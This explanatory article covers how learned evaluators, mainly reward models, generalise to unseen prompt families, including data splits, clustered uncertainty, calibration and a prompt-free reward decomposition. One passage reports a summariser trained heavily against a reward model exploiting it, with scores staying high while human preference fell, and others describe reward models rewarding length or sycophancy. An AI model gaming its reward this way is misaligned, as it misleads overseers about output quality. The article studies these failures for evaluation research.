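# Generalisation of reward models and other learned evaluators to unseen prompt families

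## Learned evaluators and the prompts they judge

A learned evaluator is a model trained to predict the verdict that a slower or more expensive judge, usually a human, would give on a response to a prompt. This verdict is called the gold label. Developers of language models use learned evaluators to train their systems, pick the best of several answers and compare systems, because there are too many responses for people to judge. An evaluator learns from gold labels on a limited set of prompts, and its users then apply it to prompts outside that set. How much accuracy it loses on the new prompts depends on how they differ from the training prompts, and researchers disagree about the size of the loss.

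### From human choices to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI took posts from the discussion site Reddit, collected several short summaries of each, and paid labellers to choose the better of two. Their published data contain 64,832 of these choices. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict which summary the labeller had preferred. The result is a reward model, a learned evaluator that gives one score to a prompt and a response, in this case the Reddit post and its summary.

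A labeller's choice is not a score, so the training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B given x) = sigmoid(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

In this formula, x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r is the score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each response has a hidden positive strength and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r gives the sigmoid. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of beating the other, and a response that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance.

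The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen summary scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen summary scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs, so confident mistakes count most.

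The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score under one prompt would not change the loss. A summary of one text that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary of another text that scores 1. For this reason, most measurements of evaluators use pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score.

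Even a perfect evaluator would not reach 100% on that measure, because people disagree. In the Reddit project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. An accuracy of 70% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often people agree on the same pairs.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) divides trained evaluators into those that output a number, those that write a critique and those that do both. Sorting evaluators by how they learned to judge helps with questions about unfamiliar prompts.

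Reward models are mostly used, as in the Reddit project, to train language models by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly. They are also used in best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Fine-tuned judges are language models trained to write a verdict, often with reasons, so they suit cases where somebody needs to know what was wrong with a response. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions on how to compare responses. Developers use it to run chat benchmarks and to produce preference data cheaply. Predictors of test results estimate whether a system will pass a given test, which saves the cost of running it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such a predictor an assessor. Any of these becomes a surrogate evaluator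 when somebody uses it to grade or rank systems in place of a more expensive judgement.

Prompted judges are a borderline case of the definition. Such a model may not have been trained on verdicts for the task at hand, and its general training data are vast and often undisclosed, so it is hard to say which prompts are familiar to it. For the other kinds of evaluator, this can be determined, at least for the labelled data, because the prompts behind the gold labels are listed.

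### Prompt families and the steps of novelty

A prompt family is a group of prompts that share a task, template, topic, source or marking scheme, so that patterns learned on some carry over to the others. Requests to summarise news articles are a plausible family. Suppose a publisher trains an evaluator on human choices between summaries of news articles, and later wants it to judge summaries of contracts. Several steps separate the news summaries from the contract summaries, and each makes the task less like the training data.

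The smallest step from the training data is a new response to a seen prompt, such as a summary of a training article by a newer language model with a different style. The next step is a reworded prompt, where the article is the same but the request changes from "summarise in two sentences" to "give the gist in two sentences". *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes a check of this kind, with every prompt in three phrasings that mean the same. A third step is a new prompt in a known family, such as a request to summarise an article published after training ended. The names, events and everything else in the article may be new, but a good summary of it looks much like a good summary of an earlier article.

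An evaluator can do well on news articles by favouring summaries that repeat the main point, which usually appears near the top. In the contract, which belongs to a new prompt family, the most important line may be a limit on liability on page nine, and a fluent summary that leaves it out is a bad summary. The evaluator may also have learned biases that did little harm on the old prompts. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a human edit improved a summary by making it shorter, their larger model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. How much such a bias reduces accuracy depends on how often longer summaries are better, which can change from one family to the next.

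These steps need separate measurements, because an evaluator that does well on one may fail on another. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses a similar division into unfamiliar responses, unfamiliar questions within a domain and unfamiliar domains. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two nearly identical designs and found that their relative performance depended on what was tested. An explicit reward model has the extra scoring layer described above. An implicit one takes its score from the probability that the language model assigns to the response, relative to a reference model. Both learned from the same general-purpose preference data, starting from the same six small language models. The implicit models tended to do worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the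 responses, but they did as well as the explicit models or better on mathematics and code, domains far from the training data.

The analyst chooses where one prompt family ends and another begins. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles, which it had not seen in training. The larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and the smaller one 62.4%. Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. An analyst who groups prompts by source will count this as a striking success on a new family. Another, who groups them by task and marking scheme, will say that both sets of prompts belong to one family, short summaries. The test also had a narrow range, since random guessing would score 50%, only about 17 points below the rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

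Differences in difficulty also make it unclear what counts as a new prompt family. The 2025 survey reports that evaluators of mathematical reasoning trained on easier problem sets lose accuracy on competition problems. It classifies this as a case of new questions in an old domain, but someone who cares about competition problems could equally call them a separate family. New families also vary in how far they are from the training domain. Zeng and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that an evaluator trained on mathematics did reasonably well in physics and chemistry but much worse in psychology and history.

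There is no neutral way to draw the boundary between prompt families, but it is sensible to start from the intended use. If the publisher has labels for news and will use the evaluator on contracts, the boundary that matters is between news and contracts, and a test on a few held-out news articles doesn't measure generalisation across it. Families can also be too broad or too narrow to be useful. Contracts are familiar by definition if all "summarisation" is one family, while every new article counts as unseen if each article is its own family.

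### Interpolation and transfer

Once the families are fixed, an evaluator can succeed in two ways. Interpolation is good performance on new examples from families in the training data, while transfer is good performance on families absent from it. The publisher's evaluator interpolates if it judges summaries of next month's news well, and it transfers if it judges summaries of contracts well.

"Interpolation" has this statistical sense throughout, but the word also has a geometric sense. Geometrically, a new point is an interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this almost never happens with data of more than about a hundred dimensions. They cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in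 d dimensions: the training set must hold more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d points before a new one is likely to land inside the hull. For a hundred dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that the difficulty arises even when the new data come from the same distribution as the old. In the geometric sense, then, an evaluator extrapolates on both next month's news and contracts, so that sense does not distinguish the two cases.

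Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of this. He compressed the activity of small image-recognition networks into as few as four or eight dimensions without losing accuracy, and most test images did fall inside the hull in that smaller space. His experiments don't show whether the same holds for large language models. But he also found that closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. Balestriero and colleagues likewise reject the hull as a guide to performance, which is the point that matters for evaluators.

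A predictor of agent success can generalise to new agent configurations but transfer poorly to new tests. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) ran language-model agents through 53 tests of operating an X-ray microscope. They used 105 configurations, varying the model, the number of agents and other settings, and trained a predictor of whether a given configuration would pass a given test. They measured its ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is random guessing. Their best predictor reached 0.78 for new configurations on tests in the training data, but fell to 0.55 when they held out whole tests.

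The predictor did worse on new tests because its strongest input was the identity of the test. It had learned which tests were easy and which were hard, which doesn't help with a test that wasn't in its training data. Measuring performance on new tests also required removing test identity from the inputs, so the two measurements differ in both the tests and the inputs. A simpler predictor, a logistic regression, scored 0.54 on the old tests and 0.53 on new ones. Its score barely fell because it had learned very little to begin with, so a small drop is not by itself a sign of a good evaluator.

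This predictor used a short list of settings, whereas a reward model built on a language model has far more information, so the numbers illustrate the pattern but don't estimate how much a reward model would lose. They do raise the question of what information an evaluator can use when the family changes. One of the assessors in *General Scales* receives ratings of each question on 18 kinds of demand. A new task can be rated this way, even though the assessor can't have memorised its pass rate. The choice of family also matters. Johnson and Abshire treated each test as its own family, while *PredictaBoard* (2025) trains predictors on one benchmark of exam questions and tests them on a different benchmark.

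### The evaluator and the model trained against it

The success of a language model trained against an evaluator does not prove that the evaluator generalises, though people sometimes take it as proof. Stiennon and colleagues tested the two separately. They trained a summariser to score highly with the Reddit reward model, gave it news articles, and had humans rate the results; it did almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries. This test showed that the summariser's skill transferred to news, but it did not test the reward model, which was used only during training on Reddit. The 66.5% agreement figure comes from the other test, in which the reward model itself judged news summaries.

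A response shift, a change in the kind of responses being judged, can also occur without a new prompt family. Light training against an earlier version of the reward model improved the summaries. Under heavier training, labellers liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, until the scores were inversely related to human preference. The task was still to summarise Reddit posts, but the summariser had moved to a kind of summary that the reward model had not learned to judge.

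An evaluator that is weak on a new prompt family may still be useful there. The 2025 survey describes experiments by Sun and colleagues in which evaluators trained only on easier mathematics problems were used on harder ones. Votes weighted by their scores picked correct answers more often than a plain majority vote. Selecting among answers requires scores that are better than chance, but they don't have to be as accurate as they are on familiar problems.

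Learned evaluators are most needed where their accuracy is hardest to check. If the publisher had lawyers with time to compare contract summaries, it could measure the evaluator's accuracy on contracts, but then it would need the evaluator less. According to the survey, correct answers are unavailable in most domains and human annotation is expensive at scale, which is why developers use reward models to filter training data. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily judge the output. On such tasks, gold labels may be doubtful even for developers who can afford them. The publisher would have a good accuracy figure for news and none for contracts. The news figure is informative about contracts only if the evaluator transfers, and the publisher has no contract labels to check whether it does.

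## How to measure performance on familiar and unseen prompt families

A publisher with no labels for contracts can learn something about transfer by withholding some of its other labels from training and testing the evaluator on them. What it learns depends on which labels it withholds. Suppose the publisher has 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries from ten kinds of document, including news articles, press releases and court judgments but not contracts. Each kind counts as one prompt family and contains 100 documents, with five pairs per document.

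### Four ways to split the data

The easiest way to split the data is randomly by row. The publisher shuffles all 5,000 pairs and sets aside a fifth as the test set. Since each document has five pairs, about 99.8% of the test pairs will come from a document that also has at least one pair in the training set. The training pairs will often include the same summaries too. If labellers preferred summary A to B and B to C in the training data, the evaluator can predict that they preferred A to C without having learned anything about summaries in general. A random split by row therefore measures how well an evaluator fills in missing labels on prompts from its training data. A team that has labelled a few pairs per prompt and wants the rest may need that figure, but it doesn't show how well the evaluator will judge summaries of next month's news.

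A split by prompt keeps all the pairs for one document on the same side, say with 80 documents of each kind in training and 20 in the test set. It is the simplest grouped split, meaning one that never separates examples from the same group, and it measures interpolation. Reworded prompts and reprinted articles have to go into the same group as the original, or the test set will contain near-copies of training prompts. Even then, features shared by a whole family, such as the layout of a court judgment, the labellers and the marking scheme, appear on both sides. This is appropriate for measuring interpolation, because next month's news will share those features too, but it is a leak if the result is taken as evidence about an unseen family such as contracts.

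A classifier can perform well on new prompts from familiar families but much worse on unfamiliar ones, as Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *READER*. Their classifier identifies which of 100 language models wrote a set of responses and does not judge quality. They gave 500 prompts to all 100 models and used five-fold cross-validation, keeping the 100 responses to each prompt in the same fold. Given 100 responses from one unknown model, all to prompts outside the training data, the classifier named the right model 96.2% of the time. However, the 500 prompts centre on software engineering and operations, so the test prompts resembled many training prompts. When the researchers gave the classifier responses to 100 mathematics problems without retraining it, its accuracy fell to 33.0%, against 1% for random guessing. A reward model might lose more or less accuracy, since recognising a writer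 is a different task, but the result shows that a test can exclude every training prompt and still contain only familiar families.

To measure transfer, the publisher has to hold out whole families, for instance by training on eight kinds of document and testing on the other two. The result applies only to those two families. An evaluator trained partly on news will probably score higher on press releases, which resemble news, than on court judgments. Training and test families can also share text. Newspapers copy passages from press releases, so an evaluator tested on press releases may have trained on summaries of the same text.

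*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) reports an extreme case of this leak, found in an audit of the author's own project, a classifier for Rwandan health centres that would sort patients' written messages by urgency. A program had generated a million training and test messages by wrapping 184 short symptom phrases in greetings, time expressions and closing lines. Two checks on one of the splits, a "family holdout", found that no family appeared on both sides and that no test message matched a training message word for word. But all 114,321 test messages contained a symptom phrase that also occurred in training. The phrase determined the correct label, so a classifier could do well on the test by remembering phrases. The file describing the split had recorded the complete overlap from the start, but nobody had read that field. This is a single author's preprint on one project, and the model sorts messages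 rather than judging responses, but the leak was established by counting and would be just as serious for an evaluator.

Software that searches for similar text will miss some of these overlaps. In a later version of the data, many complaints had two wordings, one for the patient and one for a relative. In one example from Bayizere, the two wordings shared 40% of their distinct words, but the project's duplicate check required 85%. The project instead used its authoring records, which listed the phrases that expressed the same complaint, and kept each list on one side of the split. This works only if such records exist, so a publisher that wants to test transfer later should record the source, template and author of each document when it collects the labels.

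Leave-one-family-out repeats the family split so that each family is held out once. The publisher trains ten evaluators, each on nine of the ten kinds of document, and tests each on the remaining kind. It gets ten accuracies on unseen families instead of one or two, and can see how much transfer varies. Research on automated essay scoring uses the same design, treating each essay question as a family.

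Leave-one-family-out rotation also helps with a weakness of the transfer gap, which is accuracy on familiar families minus accuracy on unseen ones. If an evaluator scores 80% on news and 70% on unseen court judgments, the ten-point gap could arise because court judgments are new to it or because they are harder to judge. To separate these explanations, the publisher can set aside some documents from every family as a permanent test set. It can then compare two evaluators on the same court judgments, one trained on other court judgments and one trained on none. Both are tested on the same documents, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, and both have trained on nine families. However, the evaluators come from different training runs, so they also differ a little by chance.

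Some leaks remain. Press releases stay in training when news is the held-out family, and the general training data of the language model underneath the evaluator may include many of the documents. The analyst can introduce another leak by using the held-out families to choose the evaluator. If the publisher tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the best accuracy on those families, that accuracy is partly due to luck.

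Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how misleading such a choice can be. They studied language-model judges that check clinical notes for errors against transcripts of the consultations. An optimisation program repeatedly rewrote the judges' instructions and kept the rewrites that scored better. The researchers split the data by consultation: 45 for the program to learn from, 20 for accepting or rejecting its rewrites, and 47 for a final test that they ran once. Their measure was close to pairwise accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge scored a flawed note below its corrected version, with half credit for ties. One rewrite gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to accept or reject rewrites, but on the 47 test consultations it scored 2.3 points lower than the original instructions, with a 95% interval from 7.4 points lower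 to 2.7 points higher.

The grouping in this study was correct, and nothing suggests that the 47 consultations were of a new kind. On the acceptance set the new instructions won eight comparisons and lost three, but a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided 23% of the time, so the gain was never distinguishable from chance. Without the final test, the researchers would have reported an improvement. An analyst who picks evaluators by their accuracy on one left-out family may likewise report a chance gain and call it transfer. The publisher can avoid this by choosing its recipe with only the nine training families, leaving out one at a time, and using the tenth only at the end.

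### New prompts and new writers

All four splits divide the data by prompt, but a test can also contain responses from language models that wrote none of the training responses. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, cross the two kinds of novelty in a grid with four cells:

| | Writers seen in training | Writers unseen in training |
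|---|---|---|
| **Prompts seen in training** | In-domain | Response-disjoint |
| **Prompts unseen in training** | Prompt-disjoint | Mutual-disjoint |

The in-domain cell holds new pairs of responses to training prompts, written by the same models that wrote the training responses. A random split by row normally falls here. A split by prompt falls in the prompt-disjoint cell if the same models wrote the responses on both sides. If the publisher has a newly released model summarise the training articles, the new summaries belong in the response-disjoint cell. If the new model summarises new articles, the summaries belong in the mutual-disjoint cell, which most resembles everyday use. The grid defines novelty by which model wrote the response, so a new model that writes just like an old one still counts as unseen.

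Comparing cells helps separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of new models' responses. A difference between in-domain and prompt-disjoint accuracy can't come from new models, because the same models wrote the responses in both. A publisher that tests only the mutual-disjoint cell sees one combined drop in accuracy and doesn't know whether to collect labels on new prompts or on new models' responses.

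In this grid, "unseen" means only that the prompt itself is absent from training. Hong and colleagues filled all four cells from one prompt collection, UltraFeedback, so their unseen prompts share a source with the training prompts. Accuracy on unseen prompts can therefore measure interpolation, as it did in the software tests of Liu and colleagues. Measuring transfer requires a third row, for prompts from unseen families. The same models should write the responses in the second and third rows. If an old model wrote the news summaries and a new one wrote the court summaries, a difference between the rows could be due to the change of model or the change of prompt family.

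### Counting families as well as pairs

After splitting its data by family, the publisher needs to know how far to trust the resulting accuracy. Suppose, in the invented example, that the ten evaluators judge 75% of the 5,000 pairs correctly when each is tested on its left-out family. Pairs from the same family are not independent tests, because an evaluator that doesn't know what matters in a court judgment will get many court pairs wrong for the same reason. The accuracy is therefore less certain than it would be with 5,000 independent pairs, for which the standard error would be the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 5,000, or about 0.6 percentage points.

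The design effect is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average. For families of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pairs in a family and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes, right or wrong, of any two pairs in the same family. With 500 pairs per family and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95. Dividing 5,000 by 25.95 gives about 193, so the 5,000 pairs carry as much information about average accuracy as 193 independent ones. The standard error is then about 3.1 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%, where the naive calculation gives 74% to 76%.

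At 75% accuracy, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the families' true accuracies have a standard deviation of nearly ten points, so 65% on one family and 85% on another would be unremarkable. Labelling more pairs in the same ten families would hardly help, because the standard error would stay above three points even with unlimited pairs. If the publisher had spread its 5,000 labels over 100 families of 50 pairs each, the standard error would have been about 1.1 points.

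The 0.05 is made up, like the rest of the example. The publisher would have to estimate the real value from the spread of accuracies across its own families, and ten families give only a rough estimate. The urgency classifier's test set had 17,942 messages built from nine sentences. Bayizere calculated that a fair test of the classifier's overall accuracy needs at least 710 distinct sentences, and warned that even this is too few, because the calculation treats items as independent and the project had no estimate of the correlation.

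A report on an evaluator should give its accuracy on each prompt family, identify the worst family, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling families. Suppose a publisher has tested an evaluator on ten families and wants to know how accurate it will be on others, such as contracts. To calculate an interval for the average accuracy, the publisher draws ten families at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, and averages their accuracies. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Resampling pairs instead would estimate only how the average might change with more pairs from the same ten families. With so few families, the interval is approximate, and it doesn't account for a family unlike any of the ten, as contracts may be.

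Accuracy on the worst family matters because an average of 75% can hide a family on which the evaluator does no better than random guessing. That accuracy also needs a confidence interval, since the lowest of ten noisy results is low partly by chance. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about two percentage points for a family with 500 independent pairs and about nine for one with 30.

An evaluation can group related prompts correctly when splitting the data and still report a confidence interval that is too narrow. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) predicted which prompts would eventually draw an unsafe response from a language model after five attempts had drawn none. They trained a predictor on the results of those first attempts and checked it against 150 further responses to each of 5,694 prompts. They split the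 prompts into five folds and kept those with the same intent together, so that the predictor could not succeed by recognising a reworded request. For one language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the tenth of the prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 25.4% of the failures that the first attempts had missed (95% interval 23.1% to 28.2%). However, they computed that interval by resampling individual prompts, which understates the uncertainty if prompts with the same intent tend to fail together. Fox and colleagues split the data by consultation and also resampled whole consultations, because pairs from one consultation share a transcript.

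### Scores across different prompts

Even a precise pairwise accuracy leaves one use of the scores untested, because it depends, like the training loss, only on score differences within a prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response, and add it to every score:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)

The added number cancels in every comparison within a prompt, so r and r′ have the same pairwise accuracy on every family, familiar or unseen. Hong and colleagues describe a reward model as a set of Bradley-Terry models, one for each prompt, that share a single network. The network gives each prompt's scores an overall level, but the comparisons contain no information about what that level should be.

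Suppose the publisher's evaluator scores a good news summary 3 and a bad one 1, and a good contract summary 7 and a bad one 5. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the bad contract summary scores higher than the good news summary, and a filter that keeps everything above 4 would keep both contract summaries and discard both news summaries.

The offset does no harm in best-of-n sampling, where all the candidates answer one prompt, and it cancels when the publisher compares two systems on the same prompts. It matters when developers filter data from many prompts with one threshold, compare systems that answered different prompts, or track an average score over time while the mix of prompts changes. For those uses the publisher needs a second test with a different kind of gold label. It can ask labellers to judge whether each summary is acceptable on its own,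 then compute how often an acceptable summary of one document outscores an unacceptable summary of another. This is the ROC-AUC calculated across prompts, and the publisher should calculate it both within families and between them.

Thresholds may fail on new data even when an evaluator still ranks responses usefully. None of the thresholds that Fox and colleagues set on their benchmark carried over to real notes from commercial products. After they reset the threshold for one of their better judges, it still found more omissions than the best of eight simpler designs, with half the rate of false alarms. One set of instructions flagged 2 of 22 flawless notes (9.1%) during development, and later flagged flawless notes in 49 of 224 judgements (21.9%). The apparent rise may only reflect a poor first estimate, since 2 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 28%.

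### Calibration and simple baselines

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't account for how confident the evaluator was. An evaluator is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often labellers prefer the higher-scored response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, a response that leads by two points should win about 88% of the time. To check calibration, the publisher sorts its test pairs into bands by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of pairs in which labellers preferred the higher-scored response.

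The publisher should measure calibration for each family separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the evaluator is 80% confident on every pair but is right on 90% of news pairs and 70% of court pairs, it will look perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. Calibration on unseen families is useful even when accuracy there is low, because the publisher can use low confidence to choose which pairs to send to a human only if the evaluator's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

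Finally, an evaluator's accuracy should be compared with that of a simple rule, which may do much better than random choice. If always choosing the longer summary is right on 68% of the pairs in some new family, an evaluator that reaches 70% improves very little on that rule. For tasks with unequal classes, the simplest rule is to give the most common answer every time. On the nine-sentence test set that Bayizere describes, this would be right for 49.95% of messages, while random guessing among the three urgency classes would be right for a third.

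Another useful baseline is an evaluator trained on the responses alone. If it does as well as the full evaluator, the full evaluator is making no effective use of the prompt. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on their classifier. Averaged over four versions, it identified the writer from a single response 48.1% of the time without the prompt and 47.6% with it. This is not a defect in a classifier meant to recognise writers, but it would be a serious one in an evaluator of summaries, which could score a fluent summary of the wrong contract as highly as a summary of the right one.

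Baselines need testing in every setting, since a rule that helps in one may hurt in another. When Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts from longest to shortest, the top tenth contained 1.64 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth for one language model, but only 0.82 times as many for the other. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed was a stronger baseline. For Qwen, it found 2.40 times as many failures as random selection, compared with 2.54 times for the trained predictor, so similarity search achieved most of the predictor's gain.

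The publisher could build a similar baseline by copying the verdict from the closest pair in the training data. On a really new family, copying should do little better than chance. If it does well, either the new family needs much the same judgements as the old ones or the split has a leak, and the publisher should check for shared text before claiming transfer. In the urgency project, a search for the nearest training phrase would have found an exact match for every test message in the family holdout.

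## The case that trained evaluators do well only on familiar prompts

A reward model can do well in training without using the prompt at all, and on the most pessimistic view of transfer, this is much of what happens in practice. Training strengthens any feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones in the data, including features that have little to do with the request, such as length, tone or the habits of the model that wrote the response. These features still predict quality on new prompts from familiar families, where the writers and labellers are much the same, but they may not in a new family. An evaluator can do well on a new family if the same features happen to predict quality there, so a few such successes don't refute the view.

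### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, trace the problem to the structure of preference data. Each training example has one prompt and two responses, and there are so many possible responses that the same two almost never appear under a second prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, so the model can reduce the loss by scoring the preferred response highly regardless of the prompt. Training doesn't correct this mistake because the data usually contain no example of the same two responses under a prompt that reverses the preference.

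Suppose the publisher's labellers compare two summaries of a court judgment, one that gives the ruling and the damages and one that is vague. The labellers prefer the first because it matches the judgment, but an evaluator that just prefers specific summaries would get the same low loss as one that checks them against the judgment. It would also prefer a specific summary of the wrong judgment to a vague summary of the right one. Labelling more summaries of the same judgment wouldn't help much, because the labellers would usually prefer the specific ones again.

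*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) similarly argues that a reward model can reduce its training loss by using attributes such as verbosity, sycophancy and tone, although the true reward should depend only on features that generalise.

Mao and colleagues tested whether real reward models neglect the prompt by running a prompt-swap test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took response pairs from two of the datasets it was trained on and subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's to get the reward gap. They then replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset and computed the gap again. The new gaps were centred on the original values. For the typical pair, the model scored the same response higher by about the same amount whatever the prompt was.

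### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues also wanted to measure how much of a gap comes from the responses alone. They treat the score as a sum of two parts. The prompt-free reward depends only on the response, while the prompt-related reward depends on the prompt and the response together. For two responses A and B to a prompt x, the gap splits in the same way:

Δr(x,A,B) = Δr_related(x,A,B) + Δr_free(A,B)

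Many pairs of numbers add up to the same gap, so the split needs another condition. Mao and colleagues choose the prompt-free gap so that, once it is subtracted, the model has no overall preference between A and B across prompts:

average over prompts x of sigmoid(Δr(x,A,B) − Δr_free(A,B)) = 1/2

They derive this condition from information theory. The prompt-related part should carry no information about which response the model prefers on average across prompts, and the prompt-free part should carry nothing beyond that overall preference. Some useless splits also meet these two requirements, such as one that makes the prompt-related part infinitely large and the prompt-free part infinitely negative. They therefore choose a qualifying split whose prompt-related preferences have the highest entropy, meaning that those preferences vary as much as possible. They prove that the condition above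 gives such a split.

The left-hand side falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so a binary search can find the gap that brings it to one half. In an invented example, a pair has a gap of 4 under its own prompt and 1 under each of two others, all weighted equally. The model's scores lie between −5 and 5, so the prompt-free gap must lie between −10 and 10. The search first tries the midpoint, 0, and gets an average of 0.81, which is too high, so it discards everything below 0. Next it tries 5 and gets 0.10, which is too low, so it discards everything above 5. It keeps halving the interval until it settles near 1.84, which leaves a prompt-related gap of 4 − 1.84 = 2.16 under the original prompt. The method requires only one reward model's scores under several prompts.

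A plain average of the gaps would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could dominate it. In an example from Mao and colleagues, A scores a million and B scores 0 under one prompt in a thousand, while B beats A by one point under all the others. A's average score is about 1,000 and B's is just under 1, although B wins under almost every prompt. The sigmoid limits each prompt's influence, so the search gives a prompt-free gap of about one point in favour of B.

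The result also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, each prompt's weight should be proportional to the probability that it would have produced the two responses. Researchers can calculate this probability if they have the model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the sampled prompts. In the example above, raising the weight of the original prompt from one third to 0.8 moves the prompt-free gap from about 1.8 to about 3.6, with no change in the scores. At a weight of 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. The method can therefore rank the pairs in a dataset, but its numbers don't measure what share of a reward model's judgement ignores the prompt.

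### Two biased datasets and a remedy

In two experiments, Mao and colleagues built training data that a model could fit by learning a shortcut. Both used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs that covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

In the first dataset, the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Under standard training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for these pairs and shrank for the other 20%, as expected if the model was learning to reward length. The model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, about the same as random guessing, and scored only 29.8% on difficult chat.

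The second dataset contained pairs of examples that could be distinguished only by their prompts. For a random half of the SHP data, the researchers added a copy of each example with an instruction to make the answer as long or as short as possible. They chose the instruction that favoured the originally rejected response and reversed the label to match. An evaluator can fit both versions only if it uses the prompt, because the same two responses appear with opposite labels. Standard training on this mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for training on the original examples alone. The model had come to favour the originally rejected responses, probably because the reversed labels can be predicted from length alone and are therefore easier to learn.

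Their remedy is to train the model only on pairs whose prompt-free gap is small or negative. At each step, the program computes this gap for the sampled pairs and puts back those above a cutoff for possible later use. It sets the cutoff by dividing recent gaps into two clusters, so the cutoff moves as the model changes. If the model prefers the chosen response regardless of the prompt, training on that pair is likely to strengthen the bias. If the bias favours the rejected response, an update will either weaken it or teach the model something about the prompt.

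Mao and colleagues report these RewardBench averages, each over three training runs:

| Training data | Base model | Standard training | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, biased towards length | Llama, 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with reversed copies | Llama, 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| RLHFlow | Llama, 8B | 72% | 82% |
| RLHFlow | Mistral, 7B | 66% | 75% |
| SHP | Llama, 8B | 63% | 72% |
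| SHP | Mistral, 7B | 55% | 64% |

Mao and colleagues sampled 300,000 examples from RLHFlow, a larger public collection, and trained an 8B model on them. Compared with standard training, their method raised accuracy from 67% to 81% on safety and from 78% to 89% on reasoning, but only from 93% to 96% on ordinary chat. The average gain was ten points, much larger than the spread of about two points between runs. RRM, a rival method that also trains on deliberately mismatched prompts and responses, averaged 77%. Mao and colleagues picked the best-performing settings for their own method, but this can't account for the gain, because the four settings they tried on SHP differed by only two points.

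It is less clear that the gain came from better use of the prompt. A pair with a small prompt-free gap will often have a small total gap too, so the method also trains the model more on pairs that are hard for it. Neither standard training nor RRM controls for that, so the comparison would need a third baseline that prioritises pairs by their total gap.

RewardBench is also an imperfect test of this point, because a model can score well on it after learning from half or less of each response. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models trained on responses cut to 40% or 50% of their length did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on whole responses, perhaps because quality usually shows early in a response. Readers also can't calculate a transfer gap from the remedy's results, because Mao and colleagues give no matching accuracy on familiar prompt families. The evaluator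 may have improved on familiar and unfamiliar prompts alike.

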